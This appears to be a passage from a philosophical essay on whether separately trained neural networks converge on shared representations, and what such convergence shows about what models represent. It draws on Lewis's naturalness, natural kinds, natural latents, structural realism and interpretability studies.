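Williams's remedy is to ask which correspondence the model exploits, which includes asking whether later processing responds to the internal relation at all. Williams cites Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, who found that adding a certain vector inside a language model turned "Poland" into "Warsaw". The same vector tended to turn other countries into their capitals, although it had no effect in 37 per cent of cases. The model's processing therefore seems to respond to some differences between vectors. Whether it responds to distance more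 generally is a separate question. It matters here because most alignment scores measure distances or neighbours, and many networks could share distances that none of them uses.

The model's success must also depend on how closely the internal relation mirrors the proposed target. Williams suggests testing this with cases where the facts and the word statistics differ. Canberra is the capital of Australia, but "Australia" may well appear more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra". A researcher could move a model's geometry closer to the facts about capitals or closer to the word statistics, and see which change improves performance more.

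Such a test can distinguish between structures that are only approximately isomorphic. As Williams notes, it can't distinguish between perfectly isomorphic ones, because any change that brought the model closer to one would bring it equally close to the other.

Williams describes how Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) shifted two language models' internal states away from the values that best encoded a city's true location. The models became worse at naming the city's country, which is evidence that they use something related to location. But the study did not compare this effect with the effect of disturbing the word statistics, so it can't show which correspondence matters more.

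What counts as better performance also depends on the model's task. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but most people haven't heard and still write "Warsaw". "Warsaw" is then wrong if the model's task is to name the true capital, but right if its task is to predict the next word. Williams argues that the model's training determines which task it has. Training on text alone rewards probable words, whereas training on people's ratings of answers can reward answers for being true.

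The last step is not fully secure, because ratings directly reward what people believe and favour the truth only as far as those beliefs are accurate. A rater who hasn't heard about Kraków, for example, will reward "Warsaw". People's beliefs are another record of the world with nearly the same structure, so choosing between truth and belief raises the same problem as choosing between colours and colour words.

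### Shared mistakes look like agreement

The disjunction problem, which Landau and Keren raise about dogs and horses in poor light, is also about mistakes, and a table of similarities can't show which of its entries are mistaken. If two vision models both place a photograph of a horse at dusk among the dogs, their alignment score rises just as it would if both had placed it correctly. We can call the placement an error only if we already know what the models' states are supposed to represent.

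Landau and Keren think the results of Gröger and colleagues give this problem practical consequences, because larger models can appear more aligned by chance. But chance alignment is a different problem. Calibration corrects for it by removing agreement that shuffled pairs would also produce. Two models that reliably confuse horses at dusk with dogs agree more than chance would predict, so calibration would not remove their shared mistake.

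Their positive suggestion draws on theories in which a state's content depends on its function. In the versions associated with the philosopher Ruth Millikan, evolution provides the function. A state represents dogs because systems of that kind evolved to use it in responding to dogs. One objection uses Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact copy of a person that lightning accidentally creates in a swamp. The copy has the same internal organisation as the person but no evolutionary history, so the theory seems to imply that its states represent nothing.

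The case is relevant to neural networks because they didn't evolve either. Landau and Keren favour Nicholas Shea's answer that a new system can acquire representations by interacting with its environment and learning from feedback. What a state represents then depends partly on how the rest of the system uses it. They therefore recommend studying how a network's components affect one another and contribute to success or failure at particular tasks. They also question whether it makes sense to assess what a model represents without specifying a task.

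### What history and use would add

Causal history can help single out one target when several share the same structure. If a network's row of four states developed from measurements of a road, that is a reason to say it represents the towns and not the greys. But a single causal chain often contains several candidates. Gulls influence what people write, and the text then influences the model, so both the gulls and the text are in the model's history.

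How a system uses its states can separate these candidates. Two systems could have the same internal geometry even though one predicts the next word in articles about the coast and the other steers a camera towards gulls. If the gulls move inland but people keep writing about them as seaside birds, the text system continues to succeed and the camera system begins to fail. On an account that ties content to successful use, the camera system's states can represent where gulls are, while the text system's states may represent only patterns in the articles. Because the geometries are identical, this difference in content must come from what the systems do.

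## Does agreement show that the target is a natural one?

How a system uses its states may determine whether they represent gulls or articles about gulls. It may also matter how natural each candidate target is. A target is natural if it follows real similarities or causal organisation in the world, unlike countless arbitrary groupings. If representations tend to have natural targets, and separately trained models converge on natural targets, then convergence might support premise 4 after all.

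### Lewis's tie-breaker

The philosopher David Lewis developed the idea in reply to Hilary Putnam, who had raised a problem about language similar to Newman's. If a theory is consistent and the world has enough things in it, someone can always assign things to the theory's words so that every sentence comes out true. So if fit alone determines meaning, even our total theory of the world can't be false. Schwarz stresses that this was the paradox Lewis wanted to dissolve.

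One problem is that there are too many properties. For any collection of things, however mixed, there is the property of belonging to it. David Lewis complained that properties in this sense carve reality at the joints "and everywhere else as well" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to David Lewis's Metaphysics*). In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he therefore singled out a small minority as natural. He argued in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) that classes whose boundaries follow objective sameness and difference are more eligible than others to be what words refer to. On this view, the more natural of two interpretations is better if both fit equally well, and it can be better even if it fits slightly worse.

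Lewis's view would help when a vision model has a state that responds to dogs and also to a horse at dusk. "Dog or horse at dusk" fits the state's responses perfectly, and "dog" fits them a little less well. But "dog" is far more natural, so on this view the state is about dogs, and its response to the horse is a mistake.

Putnam's argument concerned words, and a network's internal states are more like thoughts. Lewis held that if we start from thoughts, the same problem arises for them, and he also gave naturalness a role in fixing what thoughts are about. Philosophers disagree about how large that role is. *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* argues against the orthodox reading. Schwarz rejects the view that naturalness only chooses between grammars that give sentences the same truth-conditions, and asks what problem that would solve. *No Work For a Theory of Universals*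 proposes rebuilding Lewis's accounts, including his account of reference, without perfectly natural properties.

Even if Lewis was right, naturalness may not favour the world over the data. On one measure, a property is more natural the shorter its definition in terms of basic physical properties such as mass and charge. The definition of "gull" would be enormously long. Some pattern of light that gulls typically reflect might well have a shorter one, and if so, naturalness would favour the pattern. It is also unclear whether four towns on a road are more natural than four shades of grey.

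### Two claims about naturalness

The argument now depends on two separate claims. The first, about content, is that if several targets fit a representation about equally well, it represents the most natural of them. The second, about evidence, is that if separately trained models converge on a grouping, that grouping is probably natural.

The claim about evidence does not establish the claim about content. If models agree about gulls because gulls form a natural group, we can learn something about gulls from that agreement. But someone who thinks a language model's task is to predict words could accept this and still hold that the model's "gull" state represents the use of a word. The claim about content could also be true without convergence, since a network unlike any other might have a natural target.

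Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, observes that if neural networks discover real patterns, we should expect different designs to converge. But we can infer discovery from convergence only if convergence would be unlikely without real patterns.

### Groups that causes hold together

Philosophers call a grouping a natural kind if it reflects the structure of the natural world rather than human interests and actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) lists several proposed criteria. Members of a natural kind should share properties, and learning about some members should let us predict things about others. More contentiously, natural kinds should take part in laws of nature, form a hierarchy and have sharp boundaries. Chemical elements have sharp boundaries because no atom has between 17 and 18 protons, but biological species are harder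 cases.

Richard Boyd and Ruth Millikan offer a less strict account, on which a kind is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together for causal reasons. Gulls have webbed feet, long wings and a taste for fish because they inherited these traits from common ancestors and the traits help them survive. The cluster can have exceptions and vague edges. John Stuart Mill gave white things as a contrasting example. They share a colour but little else, so knowing that something is white doesn't help us predict whether it flies, melts or conducts electricity.

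On this account, we should expect some convergence. A learner that recognises a gull from its wings can predict its feet, its diet and its call. The same grouping therefore helps with many tasks, so learners with different tasks would benefit from finding it.

But learners can also converge where no single kind exists. Jade is two distinct minerals that look alike. Models trained on photographs of carvings or on jewellers' catalogues would probably all group the two together, but a model trained on chemical analyses would separate them. Agreement among the photograph and catalogue models would reflect a real similarity in appearance, but it would be a poor guide to the mineral kinds.

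### Natural latents

A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that a model uses to explain its observations. Two agents might make identical predictions with quite different latent variables. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) study mathematically when one agent can guarantee that its latent variable is a function of the other's, so that translation is possible.

Suppose that a bag holds two kinds of coin. One kind lands heads 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent. Someone draws a coin and tosses it in two batches of 100. Let X₁ and X₂ be the two batches and Λ the kind of coin. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

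1. *Mediation*: the batches are independent once we know Λ, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ)P(X₂ | Λ). If we know which kind of coin it is, the first batch tells us nothing more about the second.
2. *Redundancy*: each batch on its own determines Λ, at least very nearly. A batch with more than 50 heads almost certainly came from the 70 per cent coin, which gives 50 heads or fewer less than once in 10,000 batches.

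Other latent variables meet only one of the conditions:

| Latent variable | Mediation | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of coin | Yes | Very nearly |
| Kind of coin and the tosser's name | Yes | No |
| Full record of the first batch | Yes | No |
| A constant, carrying no information | No | Yes |

Suppose Alice's model uses the kind of coin as its latent variable, while Bob's uses any latent variable that satisfies mediation. Bob's variable must then account for everything one batch reveals about the other. Since each batch reveals the kind of coin, Bob's variable must contain it too, though it may also contain extra information, such as the tosser's name.

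The converse also holds. Bob could use the full record of either batch, because each trivially satisfies mediation. For Alice's variable to be a function of whatever Bob uses, it must therefore be a function of each batch alone, which is the redundancy condition.

The results tolerate small errors, which Wentworth and Lorell measure in bits (one bit is the uncertainty of a fair toss). In their example, a coin's bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and each batch has 1,000 tosses. The second batch nearly always shows which side came up more often in the first, with 0.058 bits of uncertainty remaining on average. Most of this uncertainty comes from coins with a bias within about 0.03 of a half, for which either side could be the majority. About 6 per cent of coins are this close to fair, and each contributes roughly one bit. The theorem then guarantees that the exact bias, which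 makes the batches independent once it is known, determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to the observations, that they divide the observations into the same two parts, and that each one's latent variable fully accounts for the dependence between those parts. It doesn't assume that a natural latent exists, and often none does. An exact natural latent exists only if the two parts are independent given some quantity that can be determined from either part alone.

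Wentworth and Lorell's physical example is a gas in equilibrium. Any moderately large chunk reveals the temperature, and given the temperature, the detailed states of well-separated chunks are roughly independent. They also give informal reasons why different minds might settle on natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation, which suits a system with limited capacity that has to predict one part of the world from another. It is also the largest variable that every part reveals, which suits a system that can't rely on any single input.

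This expectation is close to the natural abstraction hypothesis. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a critical essay, describes the hypothesis as the claim that a wide variety of cognitive systems should converge on certain compact, predictively useful summaries.

### From the theorem to real networks

A vision model assigns no probabilities to captions, and a language model that reads only text assigns none to photographs. They have no shared observations to agree about, so the theorem's first assumption fails in the most interesting case of convergence. The assumption comes closer to holding for two language models.

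The theorem is also about information, not representational geometry. In the two clock networks described earlier, the angle in one is a function of the angle in the other, so they would count as a success for a theory that predicts shared information, even though their neighbour overlap is zero. A function may also exist without being usable. If one network stored the kind of coin in strongly encrypted form, its state would still determine the answer, but no one could feasibly extract it without the key.

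People can also mistake a latent variable for a thing in the world. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes the statistician Brian Everitt, who criticised investigators for naming the factors in a statistical model and then implying that the factors have "a reality of their own". The same worry applies to natural latents. If photographers and writers share a preference for gulls by the sea, and a collection of photographs and a collection of texts each reveal that preference but are otherwise independent, the preference is a natural latent of the two collections. Two learners could agree on it perfectly, even though it is a fact about photographers and writers rather than about gulls.

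### Variables, scales and senses

The second assumption, that the agents divide the world in the same way, matters more than it seems. Suppose two gulls are always on the same side of a lighthouse, either about 10 kilometres east or about 10 kilometres west. Around each spot, their positions vary independently, following the same narrow bell curve. Each bird's position reveals the side, and the positions are independent given the side, so the side is a natural latent.

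We can also describe the same birds by the midpoint between them and the gap from one to the other. We can still tell the side from the midpoint, but not from the gap, which has the same distribution on both sides. None of the information is redundant now, so the side is no longer a natural latent. Physicists use both kinds of description for pairs of bodies.

A defender can reply that one division fits the world better than others. Physical influences pass between neighbouring regions, eyes and cameras sample local patches of light, and no animal has a sense organ that registers midpoints. This reply is good for photographs, where different learners do receive much the same patches. It is weaker for text, which has no such obvious division, and for science, where the centre of mass is useful even though it belongs to no single patch.

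Describing a gas also involves choices. To define its entropy, a physicist counts the molecular arrangements that share one large-scale description. Classical positions vary continuously, so the physicist has to divide them into cells, and classical mechanics doesn't fix the size of the cells. The size matters little, because changing it adds the same constant to every entropy for a given number of molecules. The choice of large-scale quantities matters more. If two isotopes of a gas mix, an observer who can't tell them apart records no change, while an observer with a mass spectrometer records a rise in entropy. Both describe the gas correctly, but they would group its states differently.

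Senses make a similar difference. Koepke and colleagues take up the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea that every organism lives in its own *Umwelt*, or perceptual environment. A tick's consists of heat gradients and a bat's of echoes, and the two may hardly overlap. They also cite the psychologist James Gibson, who held that what an organism can do shapes what it perceives. They find that vision and language models share broad categories but order the items within them differently, and conclude that the models occupy distinct *Umwelten*.

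Their conclusion counts against a single shared representation, but not against natural targets. A tick follows heat because warm-blooded animals give it off, and a bat hears echoes from real moths. Each animal responds to part of the world's structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a position of this kind, which the philosopher John Dupré calls promiscuous realism. On this view, there are countless ways to sort the world, they cut across one another, and many are equally well grounded in it. For example, gardeners call calla and canna lilies "lilies" although botanists place neither in the genus *Lilium*, and both groupings follow real similarities among plants.

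If Dupré is right, agreement between models may show that a grouping is real, but not that it is the only real one or the best. It would also show that the models have similar inputs and tasks. Today's large models mostly learn from material people made about things of roughly human size. Models trained only on protein folding or galaxy motions might agree on categories that have no counterpart in photographs and captions.

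A defender might answer that a model trained on all these sources together would find one common structure. That is possible. Instruments such as X-ray telescopes already extend human knowledge well beyond the human senses, so data isn't limited to a human perspective just because it comes from humans. But the model might instead learn categories that work at different scales and don't fit into one arrangement, as is often true of theories in physics. Existing comparisons of photographs and captions can't show which would happen.

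### What scientists have agreed on

Philosophers of science have a longer record of agreement to examine. Huh and colleagues compare their hypothesis to convergent realism, which includes the claim that the central terms of successful theories refer to real things. In 1981 the philosopher Larry Laudan attacked this view with a list of theories that were successful in their time but whose central terms, according to current science, refer to nothing. The list includes the theories of phlogiston, of caloric (a fluid thought to be heat) and of the ether thought to carry light.

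In the case of phlogiston, we can separate what its supporters agreed on from what they thought they were describing. Many eighteenth-century chemists held that burning charcoal, rusting iron and breathing animals all release phlogiston. Chemists now hold that all three involve combination with oxygen. Both theories place burning, rusting and breathing close together, and well away from melting or dissolving. If we could compare the two groups of chemists as we compare networks, their similarity tables would match well on these items. The earlier chemists' agreement was no evidence that phlogiston existed, even though the grouping they shared was a good one.

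Structural realism draws on cases like this. Culcu defines it as the view that structures exist independently in nature and that science discovers them. John Worrall defended it in 1989 by distinguishing the mathematical structure of theories, which survives when theories change, from the entities they postulate, which scientists often abandon. His main example was Augustin-Jean Fresnel's theory of light. For light that strikes glass head-on, Fresnel's equations give the reflected share as

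((n − 1) / (n + 1))²,

where n is the glass's refractive index. With n = 1.5, the share is 4 per cent. Fresnel thought of light as vibrations in an elastic ether. James Clerk Maxwell's electromagnetic theory gives the same equations, and physicists kept them after they gave up the ether.

Laudan chose his cases because they were failures, so we can't use them to estimate how often agreement is correct. Scientists also came to agree about atoms and bacteria, and those agreements have lasted. The chemists who believed in phlogiston didn't reach that belief independently, since they read one another's books, much as many models learn from the same web pages. But the cases do show that successful investigators can agree on a good structure while being wrong about what has that structure.

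Structural realism is therefore a more defensible reading of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis than convergent realism, but it gives less support to premise 4. Structural realists count structure as the lasting achievement because it survives a change of target, from phlogiston to oxygen or from the ether to the electromagnetic field, so they cannot use structure to pick out the target. Newman's objection also applies again, since almost any collection has a given structure under some relation. Lewis's distinction could help by restricting the claim to natural relations, but we would then need a reason other than shared structure to think the relation is natural.

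### Months and borders

Human-made categories are a good test of whether convergence indicates that a target is natural. Language models arrange the months in a circle, and the seasons plausibly explain much of this. But the division into twelve is a convention, and no astronomical event marks the boundary between 31 July and 1 August. Separately trained models would still agree that the two dates fall in different months.

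National borders are a harder case because people drew them, but they now have effects. Part of the border between Canada and the United States follows the 49th parallel across plains that look much the same on either side. Two towns on the Canadian side share a currency, a tax system and national news, so language models would probably agree in placing them closer together than geography alone would suggest.

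The country would count as natural on both accounts of convergence. Laws and schools keep its properties clustered together, as inheritance does for gulls. The country can also be an approximate natural latent. A large bundle of local news from either of two distant towns in the same country reveals the country, and once we know the country, the two towns' bundles may be nearly independent. Defenders of natural abstractions can accept this, because they don't require an abstraction to be free of human influence, and cars could qualify as well as trees. But "natural" then means something like "robust and useful for prediction", and agreement on a category that is natural in this sense doesn't show that its boundaries come from nature rather than from people.

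Suppose, to use invented figures, that models converge on 90 per cent of natural categories, 80 per cent of well-documented conventional categories and 5 per cent of arbitrary groupings. If a category is equally likely at the outset to be any of the three types, and models converge on it, the probabilities become about 51 per cent for natural, 46 per cent for conventional and 3 per cent for arbitrary. Convergence therefore almost rules out an arbitrary grouping but hardly helps to distinguish a natural category from a conventional one.

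Models could even converge on a category with no members. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ian Hacking contrasts child abuse, of which investigators found real cases, with satanic ritual abuse, for which a British inquiry in the 1990s found no substantiated case. Models trained on news reports from before the inquiry might well agree about what satanic ritual abuse involved and which crimes it resembled. Their agreement would come from the reports, and only an investigation outside the reports could show that the category had no members.

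Changing a convention would be more informative than adding models. Suppose every country adopted a calendar of thirteen months. Models trained on later writing would agree on thirteen points around the circle, while words for snow and harvest would keep their order through the year. The later models might agree with one another as closely as the earlier ones did, but comparing the two groups would show which parts of the arrangement depended on the calendar and which on the seasons.
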